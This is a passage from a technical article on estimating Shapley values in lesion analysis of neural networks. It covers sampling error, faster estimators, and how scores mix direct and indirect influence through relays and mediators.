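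A better test uses the standard error of each source's score, which is the standard deviation of the source's credits divided by $\sqrt{m}$. MSApy keeps a table of every source's credit in every order, which provides the values needed. The test can fail for a source that matters only in rare coalitions. If none of the sampled orders passes through one, the source's score and standard error are both 0, which can make the estimate look certain when it isn't. Maleki and colleagues make a related criticism of earlier confidence intervals that rely on the normal distribution, because the approximation becomes exact only as the number of orders grows without limit, and its error for a finite sample is unknown. For estimators that draw coalitions without replacement, *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) proposes two bootstrap methods,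 which estimate the variance by resampling the data.

The analyst can also repeat the analysis with a different random seed and check whether her conclusions hold. Fakhar and colleagues compared their influence matrix from 1,000 orders with one from 10,000 and found a correlation of 1.0. This is good evidence that the overall pattern had converged, but a correlation depends mainly on the largest entries, so it can be close to 1 while the small ones are still mostly sampling error. It also ignores errors that scale or shift every entry equally. An analyst who cares about weak influences should compare those separately, for instance by checking whether the weaker half of the entries has the same sources in the same order both times.

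When the score is the variance of a contribution over time, sampling errors inflate it, just as unshared noise does. Averaging the time courses from 10 repetitions before taking the variance reduces this bias to about a tenth, whereas averaging the 10 variances does not remove it.

### Cheaper estimators

MSA studies have mostly used plain permutation sampling. The MSApy page still lists other estimation methods as future work, and Dixit and colleagues name better permutation sampling as a future improvement. Elsewhere in machine learning, researchers have developed many faster Shapley value estimators, which make different trade-offs for speed.

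#### Truncation and the bandit algorithm

*Neuron Shapley* cuts the computation to about a tenth by stopping each order early. Removing around 10% of the filters at random from Inception-v3, an image classifier with about 17,000 of them, was enough to ruin its accuracy. Further lesions could do little more damage, so the method gives the remaining filters in the order a credit of zero without running the network.

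Truncation ignores the effects that the remaining units would have had in a heavily damaged network. The resulting error is usually small when the outcome is accuracy, but it can be serious when the outcome is a target's activity. Suppose a target T is active if a source A is intact or an inhibitor I is lesioned. Lesioning A first silences T, and then lesioning I reactivates it. The exact scores are 1/2 for A and −1/2 for I. If the analyst stops each permutation as soon as T is silent, I scores 0 because the reactivation is never measured.

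*Neuron Shapley* combines truncation with a method for the *multi-armed bandit* problem, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines in as few plays as possible. The algorithm looks for the $k$ units with the highest scores. After each order, it updates every unit's average credit and a confidence interval around it. It then continues sampling only units whose interval contains the $k$-th largest estimate, allowing for a small tolerance, because the others are clearly above or below the cutoff. It stops when no uncertain units remain.

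With $k = 100$, the bandit method needed 8.7% as many samples as plain sampling on a smaller image classifier with 2,976 filters. The two methods' scores had a rank correlation of 0.988. On Inception-v3, the full algorithm took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each. The paper reports about 45 million forward passes for this run, but its breakdown (3,000 orders, most stopping before 1,500 removals) gives at most about 4.5 million batches of 128 images.

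The bandit method suits a search for the most important units, and *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) uses the same approach for that. The method is less suitable for an influence matrix, where weak entries matter too, because it stops sampling most units while their estimates are still rough. Units also end up with different numbers of samples, so the scores need not sum to the total. The saving in runs can be smaller than the saving in samples, because when only scattered units still need sampling, they no longer share runs with their neighbors in the order, and each sample takes two runs.

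#### Stratified and paired sampling

Stratified sampling draws a set number of coalitions of each size, following the form of the Shapley formula that averages contributions within each size, then across sizes. *Relation-Stratified Sampling for Shapley Values Estimation in Relational Databases* (2025) describes the usual refinement of sampling more at sizes where contributions vary more. *Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation* (2022) proves that when the samples are divided optimally among the sizes, the variance is no greater than that of permutation sampling with the same number of marginal contributions.

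But stratified sampling can require twice as many runs for the same number of marginal contributions, because consecutive contributions no longer share a run. With 4,096 sources and 4,096 possible coalition sizes for each, even one sample per combination would take about 34 million runs, eight times as many as 1,000 complete orders. *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* (2023) avoids this by using each coalition's value in the estimates for all sources at once. The estimate for a source is the average value of coalitions that contain it minus the average value of those that do not, with suitable weights for coalition size.

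Paired sampling is simpler. Whenever the analyst runs a coalition $S$, she also runs its complement $S^c$, in which the intact and lesioned sources swap places. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why this helps. Any game is the sum of an odd part and an even part:

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S) = \frac{v(S) - v(S^c)}{2}, \qquad v_{\text{even}}(S) = \frac{v(S) + v(S^c)}{2}$$

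The even part is the same for a coalition and its complement, so it contributes nothing to any Shapley value. For example, if T is on only when two sources are both intact or both lesioned, each source has a Shapley value of 0. Pairing cancels the even part, which would otherwise only add noise.

In permutation sampling, pairing means using each order together with its reverse. One pair gives exact scores for any network whose sources interact at most two at a time, such as the OR network, where each source scores 1/2. Networks with higher-order interactions still need many pairs. For example, in the three-source network, the order B, A, C and its reverse both give all the credit to A.

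Pairing does not always reduce the error for a given number of runs. Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *Adalina*, prove for a family of estimators that pairing helps if the product $v(S)\,v(S^c)$ is positive on average. A target whose activity is never negative easily meets this condition. Pairing can make the estimate worse if a coalition and its complement tend to give values of opposite sign, as they may with tanh units.

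#### Regression on sampled coalitions

Another approach fits a model to the sampled coalitions. The model has one coefficient per source and predicts a coalition's value by adding the coefficients of its intact sources to the value of the fully lesioned network. If the analyst fits it to every coalition, using particular weights for the different coalition sizes and requiring it to match the intact network's value, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values, even when the network is far from additive. KernelSHAP and its successor LeverageSHAP fit the same model to a sample of coalitions, so every run provides information about every source.

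More recent methods fit richer models. RegressionMSR fits decision trees and then corrects for what they miss. OddSHAP, which Fumagalli and colleagues introduce, uses decision trees to find the combinations of players that matter most and then fits only the odd part of the game. They tested these and other estimators on eight games with 14 to 101 players, allowing roughly 100 runs per player, about the cost of 100 orders. The table gives the mean squared error in four of the games as a multiple of the error of permutation sampling, calculated from their rounded results. (SVARM is an estimator that, like the 2023 method above, does without marginal contributions.)

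| Estimator | 14 players | 30 players | 60 players | 101 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVARM | 0.6 | 32 | 17 | 5.6 |
| LeverageSHAP | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| RegressionMSR | 0.05 | 2.7 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| OddSHAP | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The mean squared error of permutation sampling is inversely proportional to the number of orders, so a value of 0.2 means permutation sampling would need five times as many runs to reach the same error. LeverageSHAP is better than permutation sampling in all eight games. OddSHAP usually does better than LeverageSHAP, but its developers ran the comparison, and the largest game was far smaller than a layer of 4,096 units.

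Some regression methods fit a flexible model and report its Shapley values directly. These values can remain wrong even with unlimited runs if the model cannot represent the network. LeverageSHAP, RegressionMSR and OddSHAP, however, converge to the correct values. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) also guards against a poor model by applying paired sampling to the differences between the network's values and the model's predictions.

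Size is another obstacle, because a model with a term for every pair of 4,096 units would have about 8.4 million terms, and the time to fit it grows with the square of that number. Li and colleagues designed Adalina for large games. Its memory use grows only in proportion to the number of players, and they prove that the number of runs it needs for a given accuracy does too. The guarantee covers the combined error of all the scores (the square root of the sum of their squared errors), which is at least as large as the error of any one score.

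Some analysts use fewer runs than there are units. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) ranks the 1,152 attention heads of a language model that passes information to another model. It uses 200 runs, each with a random 5% of the heads lesioned, and fits an additive model with a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero. Lesioning each head separately would have taken 1,152 runs, and sampling 1,000 permutations would have taken over a million. The paper rightly calls the result a ranking heuristic. The coefficients estimate each head's effect in a nearly intact network, so they are not Shapley values. They are also a poor guide to redundancy, because any given pair of heads is lesioned together in about one run in 400, and most pairs are never lesioned together in 200 runs. If two heads can replace each other, both may look unimportant, as they may with single lesions.

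#### Grouping units

Treating groups of units as players reduces the number of runs for any of these methods. If an analyst divides 4,096 units into 64 groups of 64, then 1,000 orders take 64,000 runs instead of 4.1 million. She can then split the highest-scoring group into its 64 units and keep the other 63 groups whole, which makes 127 players and takes another 127,000 runs. The two stages together take less than a twentieth as many runs as the full analysis.

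Grouping changes the scores and can also make the search miss important units. A group with one strong exciter and one equally strong inhibitor may score close to zero, so the analyst would have no reason to split it. Grouping is safer when the units in a group do similar things, but the analyst may not know which units are similar before running the analysis.

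## How a Shapley score mixes direct and indirect influence

An entry in an influence matrix is a single number, even if the source reaches the target by several routes. For example, a network might have two sources, A and B, and a target, T. A and B each have a drive of 1, meaning an input that does not come from other units. A sends its output to B with a weight of 2 and to T with a weight of 1, and B sends its output to T with a weight of 3. Each unit adds up what it receives.

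| Intact sources | Output of A | Output of B | Activity of T |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| A and B | 1 | 3 | 10 |

If A returns first, it adds 1 and B then adds 9. If B returns first, it adds 3 and A then adds 7. The Shapley value of A is therefore (1 + 7)/2 = 4, and that of B is (9 + 3)/2 = 6.

With B lesioned, A can affect T only through its own connection, so its marginal contribution of 1 is its direct effect. With B intact, A also raises B's output by 2, which raises T by another 6, so its marginal contribution of 7 is its total effect. A's score of 4 is the average of the two, and restoring A does not change T by 4 in any coalition.

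A's score mixes a direct effect with an indirect one, while B's mixes the signal B produces with the one it relays from A. B has only one route to T, and its marginal contribution rises from 3 to 9 when A is intact because B then passes on A's signal as well as its own. Lesioning a unit downstream of a source closes one of the source's routes, whereas lesioning a unit upstream removes part of the signal the source sends.

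The average can be misleading when the direct and indirect routes have opposite signs. Suppose A's connection to T has a weight of −4 instead of 1, so that A inhibits T directly and excites it through B. A's marginal contribution is then −4 with B lesioned and 2 with B intact, so its score is −1. From this score, A appears to suppress T, yet lesioning A in the intact network lowers T's activity by 2. With a weight of −3, A would score 0, although restoring A would lower T's activity by 3 with B lesioned and raise it by 3 with B intact.

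### The order of lesions

What A scores depends on how often B is already out when the analyst lesions A. If she lesions B before A in a proportion $w$ of the orders, the scores are

$$\gamma_A = 1w + 7(1-w), \qquad \gamma_B = 9w + 3(1-w)$$

MSA draws every lesion order with equal probability, so $w$ is 1/2. Always lesioning A first sets $w$ to 0 and measures A's total effect, while always lesioning B first measures A's direct effect. The scores add up to 10 for every value of $w$, so you can't tell from the sum which effect an analysis has measured.

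*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) introduced this kind of weighting for a model's input features, for use when the analyst knows that some features cause others. *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023) describes the choice as whether to give the shared contribution to root causes or to immediate causes. In the network above, the shared contribution is the 6 that T receives from A through B, and all of it goes to whichever of A and B is always lesioned first.

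In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) split each marginal contribution into a direct and an indirect part, for features that influence one another. Adding a feature to a coalition fixes it at its observed value, and the features outside the coalition still respond to it. A feature added first therefore shows its total effect, and a feature added last shows only its direct effect. Lesion analysis reverses this order, because the units outside the coalition are silent and cannot respond. A unit added first shows only its direct effect, and a unit added last shows its total effect.

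If A and B in the network above are treated as features with observed values of 1 and 3 and averages of 0, the method of Heskes and colleagues gives A a contribution of 7 when it is added first and 1 when it is added second. The lesion results are the reverse, but the average is 4 in both cases. The usual rule of adding causes before their effects therefore gives A the full 7 in their setting, whereas restoring A before B in a lesion study gives it 1.

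Whether to restrict the order depends on the purpose. Heskes and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts bicycle rentals from the season, the weather and a long-term trend. They compared a day in October with one in December, both at about 13 degrees, which is low for October and high for December. When season had to come before temperature, season received nearly all the credit, while the ordinary average credited both. They suggest that people judging a sequence of events tend to blame the root cause, but may otherwise average over possible scenarios. These arguments concern what people find natural in an explanation, whereas an analyst of a simulated network usually wants to measure one particular effect and can choose the order that does so.

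Restricting the order means giving up symmetry, which can produce arbitrary results. Heskes and colleagues describe a network trained to output 1 only when exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1. When the output is 1, each input scores 1/4. If the analyst declares that one input precedes the other, the scores become 0 and 1/2, even if the supposed causal link has a strength of zero. The same problem can arise with lesions. In the earlier AND network, whichever source the analyst always lesions first gets all the credit, although neither source acts on the other.

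In a recurrent network, A and B may drive each other, so no order puts every cause before its effects. *cc-Shapley* (2026) raises a different objection to asymmetric Shapley values. It finds that how a mediator changes a feature's score depends on whether the features cause the predicted quantity or are caused by it. This matters little in a feedforward network, where the sources act on the target and never the reverse.

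### The equal-division rule

MSA splits the 6 evenly between A and B, and it makes the same kind of split in every network whose units only scale and sum their inputs. In such a network, T's activity is a sum of signals, each of which starts from one unit's drive and follows a path of connections to T. A signal's size is that drive multiplied by all the weights along the path, and lesioning any unit on the path stops the signal.

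Take one path with $m$ units on it, not counting T. As the analyst restores the units in a random order, the signal gets through when the last of the $m$ units returns, and that unit receives all the credit for it. Each of the $m$ units is equally likely to be last, so on average each receives $1/m$ of the signal. By the additivity axiom, a unit's score is the sum of its shares over all the paths it lies on:

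$$\gamma_i = \sum_{p \ni i} \frac{c_p}{m_p}$$

Here $c_p$ is the signal carried by path $p$, and $m_p$ is the number of distinct units on the path, not counting T.

| Path | Signal | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to T | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B to T | 1 × 3 = 3 | 0 | 3 |
| A to B to T | 1 × 2 × 3 = 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Sum | 10 | 4 | 6 |

This rule has a more general version in game theory. The *Harsanyi dividend* of a coalition is its value minus the dividends of all the smaller coalitions inside it. For A and B together, it is 10 − 1 − 3 = 6. The Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the coalition's members, a standard result that Czarnecki, Korniak and colleagues derive in *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025). *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2021) proves the same for the inputs of a deep network, where an effect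 that requires several input variables is split equally among their scores.

The scores would also add up if the split were unequal. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) describes a family of scores that divide the dividends by weights the analyst chooses, and every score in the family satisfies efficiency. For example, giving A five of the six units that pass through B would make the scores 6 and 4. The equal split follows from the symmetry axiom. The signal needs both A and B, so they are interchangeable in that part of the game, even though A starts the signal and B only passes it on.

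#### Loops and signals over time

In a recurrent network, a signal can pass through the same unit many times. The rule still counts that unit once, because one lesion blocks every pass. Suppose B also sends its output back to A with a weight of 1/4. Once the activity settles, A's output is 2.5, B's is 6 and T's activity is 20.5. A signal can now circle between A and B any number of times before reaching T, so there are infinitely many routes, but every route that uses both units belongs to the same dividend, 20.5 − 1 − 3 = 16.5. A and B each receive half of it, 8.25, for scores of 9.25 and 11.25.

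When the outcome is a signal, the rule applies at each moment, so it describes the contributions over time in the linear version of the brain model by Fakhar and colleagues, where each region is driven by its own noise input. They summarize each contribution by its variance, which falls with the square of the region's share. A region credited with half of a signal gets a quarter of its variance, and one credited with a third gets a ninth. Long paths therefore count for less in a matrix of these variances, even if the signal loses no strength along the way.

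#### Where the path interpretation fails

The Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the units that share it in any network, but the dividends correspond to paths only if the network is linear. In the earlier tanh example, two waves with values of 1 and 0.5 gave an output of 0.905. Alone, they would produce 0.762 and 0.462, which add up to 0.319 more than the joint output. The pair therefore has a dividend of −0.319, which lowers each wave's score by half of 0.319. Neither wave acts on the other, and the dividend comes entirely from the flattening of the tanh function. In a nonlinear network, a score can therefore mix direct and indirect effects with interactions at the target.

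Even with a complete set of coalition values, an analyst cannot tell these cases apart. Three quite different networks produce the values 0, 1, 3 and 10:

| Network | A's score with T as target | B's score with T as target | A's influence on B | B's influence on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A drives B with weight 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| B drives A with weight 6 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| A and B are unconnected, and T adds 6 times their product | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

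In all three networks, A and B have drives of 1 and connect to T with weights of 1 and 3, and restoring A when B is intact adds 7 to T. But in the second network, 6 of the 7 come from B's drive and are relayed by A, while in the third, those 6 arise at T. The analyst can read the values 1 and 7 as the direct and total effects of a signal that starts in A only if they know the wiring or have measured how A and B influence each other, as in the last two columns.

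### How relays change the score

A unit that produces no activity of its own can still get a high score. If B's drive is 0, it only passes on what it receives from A. T's activity is then 7, and A's score is 1 + 3 = 4 and B's is 3.

Musegaas, Dietzenbacher and Borm (2016), in *On Shapley Ratings in Brain Networks*, find a similar kind of credit in wiring diagrams, without simulating any activity. They define a coalition's value as the number of ordered pairs of regions joined by a directed path inside it. In a chain of three regions, the full coalition has a value of 3. The middle region scores 4/3 and the outer ones 5/6 each, because the path between the outer two runs through the middle one. When they applied the method to 30 areas of the macaque visual cortex, V4 ranked first.

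#### Whether a relay deserves credit

Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, propose a measure under which a pure relay scores 0. In their example, a late train delays a second train, which delays a third. The second train's *intrinsic contribution* is only the delay it adds itself. They compute such contributions by writing the target as a function of the independent noise that enters at each unit and treating the noise terms as the players. The outcome is the target's uncertainty, measured by variance or entropy.

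The same idea works for activity. If the analyst removes only a unit's drive and lets the unit keep relaying signals, A scores 7 and B scores 3 in the original network. When B's drive is 0, A still scores 7 and B scores 0. In a feedforward linear network, this method gives the same scores as always lesioning each unit before the units it feeds into.

Janzing and colleagues accept that measures other than the intrinsic contribution can be valid. In another of their examples, three people write a document in turn, each adding a section and passing it on. The second writer could have corrected the first section, so the third might reasonably blame her for an error in it, even though she didn't write it. MSA likewise credits a relay for the signal it passes on, because T would lose the signal without it. This is useful for deciding where to block a signal, but the intrinsic contribution is better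 for tracing where the signal came from.

#### Relays in series and in parallel

A's score also depends on how many relays lie along its route. If a second relay, C, takes B's signal and passes it on to T at full strength, the signal of 6 passes through three units and each gets 2. A's score therefore falls from 4 to 3. A's total effect is still 7, because lesioning A alone removes the same amount as before.

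| Relays carrying the signal of 6 | A's score | Score of each relay | A's direct effect | A's total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Two in series | 3 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Five in series | 2 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Two in parallel | 4 | 1.5 | 1 | 7 |

With $k$ relays in series, A scores $1 + 6/(k+1)$, which approaches its direct effect of 1 as the chain grows. When units are restored in random order, a longer chain is less likely to be intact when A returns, so A gets credit less often for the signal the chain carries.

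This is awkward because the number of relays depends partly on how the analyst describes the network. Janzing and colleagues note that another node can always be inserted into a causal chain, since any signal can be inspected just after it leaves its source. Such a node doesn't change their measure. With MSA, the source of a pathway scores lower when the pathway is modeled as three regions than when it is modeled as one, even if the two models behave identically. Adding a layer that only copies its input would likewise lower the scores of earlier units for targets beyond that layer. Leaving the extra relay off the list of players avoids this and returns A's score to 4, but the analyst has to know that the unit is only a relay.

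Parallel relays don't have this effect. If two units each carry half of B's signal, A's two indirect paths carry 3 each, and A gets half of each. A's score is still 1 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 4, and the two relays share the 3 that B used to get. So in a linear network the score depends on the strength of each path and the number of units on it, but not on the number of paths by itself.

This result does not extend to networks with thresholds. A scores 1/2 in the earlier AND network but 2/3 in the three-source network, where C can replace B.

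### Sorting pairs by whether a connection exists

Studies that use MSA often separate direct from indirect influence using the wiring diagram. Fakhar and colleagues count all influence between connected regions as direct and the rest as indirect. *Causal influences decouple from their underlying network structure in echo state networks* defines the two in terms closer to paths: direct interactions rely on structural connections, and indirect ones run through intermediate nodes. But an influence matrix has only one entry for each source and target, so comparing it with the wiring diagram can show which pairs are connected but can't divide a pair's influence among the paths between them.

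In the original network, A and T are connected, so all 4 points of A's score count as direct influence, although 3 of them come from the signal that runs through B. The matrix's two other nonzero entries, A's influence of 2 on B and B's influence of 6 on T, are also between connected units. The sorting therefore yields no indirect influence, even though the path from A through B carries 6 of the 10 units of T's activity.

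A very small change in a connection can also move the whole score from one category to the other. If the analyst deletes the connection from A to T, A's score falls to 3, all of which counts as indirect. If she then restores the connection with a weight of 0.001, the score becomes 3.001, all of which counts as direct. She knows which connections exist in a simulated network, but in a brain, whether a weak connection appears in the diagram may depend on the imaging method and on the cutoff below which researchers discard connections.

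Choosing different units can also move a pair from one category to the other. Inserting a relay into A's connection to T would leave A and T without a direct connection, and merging B and C into one region would reduce a path's intermediate stops from two to one. An analyst who compares the share of indirect influence in two networks should therefore use units of similar size in both.

Sorting pairs is still useful, mainly for the pairs without a connection. If the wiring diagram is complete and the runs share the same noise, a score clearly different from zero for such a pair means that the influence passed through other units. This takes no extra runs and shows how far influence extends beyond a unit's immediate neighbors. In a linear network with only positive weights, the sum of these scores is also a lower bound on the total indirect influence in the matrix, because sorting can count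 indirect influence as direct but never the reverse.

For connected pairs, the analyst can compare the score with the strength of the connection. A's drive and its weight to T account for only 1 of its 4 points, so other units must be involved. Fakhar and colleagues use similar reasoning when they attribute unexpectedly strong influence across weak connections to parallel routes. But the excess alone does not identify the route. B's drive and weight account for 3 of its 6 points, yet B has no indirect route to T. The other 3 are its share of A's signal, which also crosses the connection from B to T. To separate these components, the analyst has to intervene on individual connections or paths instead of lesioning whole units.

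## Ways to isolate the influence carried by a connection or a path

In the network from the previous section, A and B each have a drive of 1. The connection from A to B has a weight of 2, the one from A to T has a weight of 1, and the one from B to T has a weight of 3. A therefore sends T a signal of 1 directly and a signal of 6 through B. Lesioning A stops both signals, so separating them requires intervening on connections or paths.

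### Lesioning connections

The simplest way to isolate a connection's influence is to delete the connection and repeat the analysis. Without the connection from A to T, A's score falls from 4 to 3 and B's stays at 6, so the direct connection contributed 1 of A's 4 points.

The same method's results are easy to misread when the connection is part of a longer path. Deleting the connection from A to B lowers T's activity by 6, which is the whole signal, but A's score falls by only 3 because A shares the credit with B, whose score also falls by 3. An analyst who only wants to know what a connection carries in the intact network can compare T's activity with and without it, which takes two runs and no Shapley values. But cutting one connection can miss redundancy, as lesioning one unit can.

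Treating the connections as players solves this problem. All units keep their drives, and a lesion stops the signal on one connection.

- A to T adds 1 to T's activity in every coalition, so it scores 1.
- A to B adds 6 if the connection from B to T is intact and nothing otherwise, so it scores 3.
- B to T adds 9 if the connection from A to B is intact and 3 otherwise, so it scores 6.

The scores add up to 10. A's outgoing connections total 4 and B's total 6, the same as their scores as units. The two analyses always agree in this way in a linear network without loops, because each unit on a path except T has exactly one outgoing connection on that path, and both analyses divide the path's signal equally.

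Connection scores therefore have the same drawback as unit scores. The signal of 6 crosses two connections, so each gets a score of 3. If a relay between B and T adds a third connection, the score of the connection from A to B falls to 2, although it still carries the same signal.

The number of connections is a bigger obstacle. Two fully connected layers of 4,096 units have about 16.8 million connections between them, so 1,000 orders would take about 16.8 billion runs. Treating only T's incoming connections as players takes far fewer runs. In the small network, A to T then scores 1 and B to T scores 9. These scores show which neighbors pass the influence to T, but not where it started.

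### Pearl's direct and indirect effects

The analyst can also hold the mediator, B, fixed instead of cutting a connection. B's output in the intact network is 3. When she lesions A but keeps B at 3, T's activity falls from 10 to 9, so the direct effect is 1. When she leaves A's signal to T intact but sets B to 1, its output when A is lesioned, T's activity falls from 10 to 4, so the indirect effect is 6.

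Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defined these two quantities for causal models in general. Let $T(a, b)$ be T's activity when A's direct signal is $a$ and B's output is $b$, and let $B_1$ and $B_0$ be B's outputs with A intact and with A lesioned. If we take the intact network as the reference and count losses as positive, the effects are

$$\text{direct} = T(1, B_1) - T(0, B_1) = 10 - 9 = 1$$

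$$\text{indirect} = T(1, B_1) - T(1, B_0) = 10 - 4 = 6$$

$$\text{total} = T(1, B_1) - T(0, B_0) = 10 - 3 = 7$$

Pearl called these effects *natural* because the mediator takes a value it would have had anyway, with or without the source. A *controlled* direct effect holds the mediator at a value the analyst chooses. The marginal contribution of A with B lesioned is a controlled direct effect, with B held at 0. In a linear network, the direct effect is the same whichever value is chosen.

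The level at which we hold a mediator can greatly change the direct effect we measure. Pearl's example is a patient who takes aspirin only if he receives a certain treatment, which works only in combination with aspirin. The treatment has no direct effect if we hold his aspirin at zero, its level without treatment, but it works if we hold the aspirin at a higher level. The indirect effect has no controlled version, because no choice of values for the mediators blocks the direct connection.

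Natural effects are hard to measure in people because the experimenter would have to find out how much aspirin each patient takes without the treatment, then give the same patient the treatment with that amount of aspirin. In a simulated network, the analyst can run the same network again with the same inputs and noise. If there are several mediators, she only needs to hold fixed the units that feed T directly. In a recurrent network, she has to replay their whole time course.

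Pearl also defined *path-specific* effects, for cases where a source influences the target by many routes. Each unit on the chosen path receives the new value from the unit before it, while all other inputs keep their reference values. A unit that feeds two paths can therefore send a different value along each.

### Why the parts may not add up

In the linear network, the direct effect of 1 and the indirect effect of 6 add up to the total effect of 7. Now suppose that T responds only to input above a threshold of 5:

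$$T = \max(0, A + 3B - 5)$$

The table shows what happens when the analyst closes A's two routes to T separately and together. B keeps its own drive throughout.

| A's direct route | A's route through B | Input to T | T's activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Open | 10 | 5 |
| Closed | Open | 9 | 4 |
| Open | Closed | 4 | 0 |
| Closed | Closed | 3 | 0 |

Closing only the direct route reduces T's activity by 1, and closing only the indirect route reduces it by 5. Closing both reduces it by 5 rather than 6, because closing the indirect route alone already silences T.

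The numbers change again if the analyst starts with both routes closed. Opening only the direct route adds nothing, opening only the indirect route adds 4, and opening both adds 5. One unit of activity therefore depends on both routes being open. Nothing about the network determines which route that unit should be attributed to, so any division of the total into a direct and an indirect effect has to assign it by convention.

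| Convention | Direct | Indirect | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close each route alone in the intact network | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Open each route alone with the other closed | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Open the direct route first | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Open the indirect route first | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Average the two orders | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5 |

The first convention counts the shared unit twice, and the second leaves it out. Both are still the right measures for some purposes. The first measures how much the network would lose if one route failed, and the second measures how much a route can contribute without the other. The next two conventions assign the shared unit to whichever route opens second. The last splits it evenly, which gives the Shapley values of the two routes.

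Pearl proved a general version of this, in which the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. Here, restoring A's route through B adds 4, and removing the direct route from the intact network changes T by −1, so the total is 4 − (−1) = 5. In a linear network, reversing a change only flips the sign of its effect, so the total is the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

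Epidemiologists had already paired the effects so that they add up. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) recounts that James Robins and Sander Greenland defined a "pure" direct effect and a "total" indirect effect in 1992, and that Pearl later renamed the pure direct effect "natural". This pairing corresponds to opening the direct route first. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) describes the same pairing for any set of paths: the pure effect along the chosen paths plus the total effect along the remaining ones equals the whole effect. If the order matters, it is more informative to report both splits, or to report the interaction separately (here 0 direct, 4 indirect and 1 shared).

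The threshold also affects the Shapley values. A and B now score 2.5 each when the players are units. If the players are connections instead, A to T scores 1/3, while A to B and B to T score 7/3 each. A's outgoing connections total 8/3, which no longer matches A's score of 2.5 as a unit.

### Splitting a Shapley value into direct and indirect parts

Pearl's effects describe one change to one network, whereas a Shapley value averages over many coalitions. The *causal Shapley values* of Heskes and colleagues, which score input features, combine the two. When a feature joins a coalition, the calculation has three steps:

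1. Record the average prediction with the features already in the coalition fixed at their observed values.
2. Fix the new feature as well, but leave the distribution of the features outside the coalition unchanged. The change in the prediction is the direct part.
3. Let the features outside the coalition respond to the new feature. The further change is the indirect part.

Averaging each part over all orders gives two numbers that add up to the feature's score. The results below use A and B as features again, with observed values of 1 and 3 and averages of 0.

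| Order of adding | A, direct | A, indirect | B, direct | B, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| B, then A | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

A's score of 4 is therefore the sum of a direct part of 1 and an indirect part of 3. The indirect part is half of Pearl's indirect effect because the average includes the order in which B is fixed first, so that A cannot affect it.

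The same split into direct and indirect parts works for lesions. Whenever the analyst restores A, she adds one run in which every other unit except T keeps the output it had before A was restored. The direct part is 1 whether or not B is lesioned. The indirect part is 0 with B lesioned and 6 with B intact, so the averages are again 1 and 3. This requires at most one extra run per marginal contribution, and the analyst needs no statistical model of how B responds to A, because the simulation computes the response.

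In the network with the threshold, this procedure divides A's score of 2.5 into 0 direct and 2.5 indirect. Letting B respond first and then adding A's direct signal would give 0.5 direct and 2 indirect. Heskes and colleagues always measure the direct part first, so any interaction between the two routes counts as indirect.

#### Restricting the order

*Asymmetric Shapley values* restrict the order of the units instead of splitting each contribution. A scores 7 under one fixed order and 1 under the other. The difference of 6 is A's indirect effect, but neither order alone separates direct and indirect effects.

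*Asymmetric Shapley values* shows how much the order of features can matter in practice, using a neural network trained on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value. But when age, sex, native country and race had to come before the other eight features, such as marital status and occupation, sex received the largest score, with about 3% of the model's accuracy attributed to it.

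This suggests, but does not prove, that sex affects the prediction largely through the other features. The method predicts the missing features from the known ones, so it also counts correlations that have other causes. Heskes and colleagues show that when two features are related only through a hidden common cause, this approach can credit one feature with the other's effect on the prediction, even though changing the first would not change the second. Their own Shapley values avoid this error if the analyst correctly specifies which features share a hidden cause.

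*shapr* (2025), a software package for R and Python, computes both kinds of value. The user supplies at least a partial causal order of the features and, for causal Shapley values, also states which groups of features have hidden common causes. Heskes and colleagues warn that the calculation can take considerably more computation than ordinary feature attribution, because it has to sample the features that respond.

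### Shapley Flow

Causal Shapley values still divide the indirect signal between A and B. Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020), in *Shapley Flow*, object that a feature then loses importance just because someone added a variable downstream of it. Their method assigns credit to the connections of a causal graph instead of its nodes, and every connection on a path gets full credit for the signal it carries.

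The calculation starts with all sources at their background values. It sends one source's new value along one connection, then from unit to unit until it reaches the output, and credits each connection on that route with the whole change in the output. It then backs up to the last unit with an unused connection and continues from there. Once it has followed every route, it repeats the process with different orders of connections at each unit and averages the results.

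In the linear network, with the two drives as sources, the credits differ from those in the game where connections are players:

| Connection | Score as a player | Credit in Shapley Flow |
|---|---|---|
| A to T | 1 | 1 |
| A to B | 3 | 6 |
| B to T | 6 | 9 |

In Shapley Flow, the credit entering each unit before T equals the credit leaving it. B, for example, receives 6 from A and 3 from its own drive, and sends on 9. The credits of all three connections add up to 16 because the signal of 6 crosses two of them, so they are not shares of T's activity, which is 10. The credits of the two connections into T, from A and from B, do add up to 10, as do the credits on any other complete cut between the drives and T.

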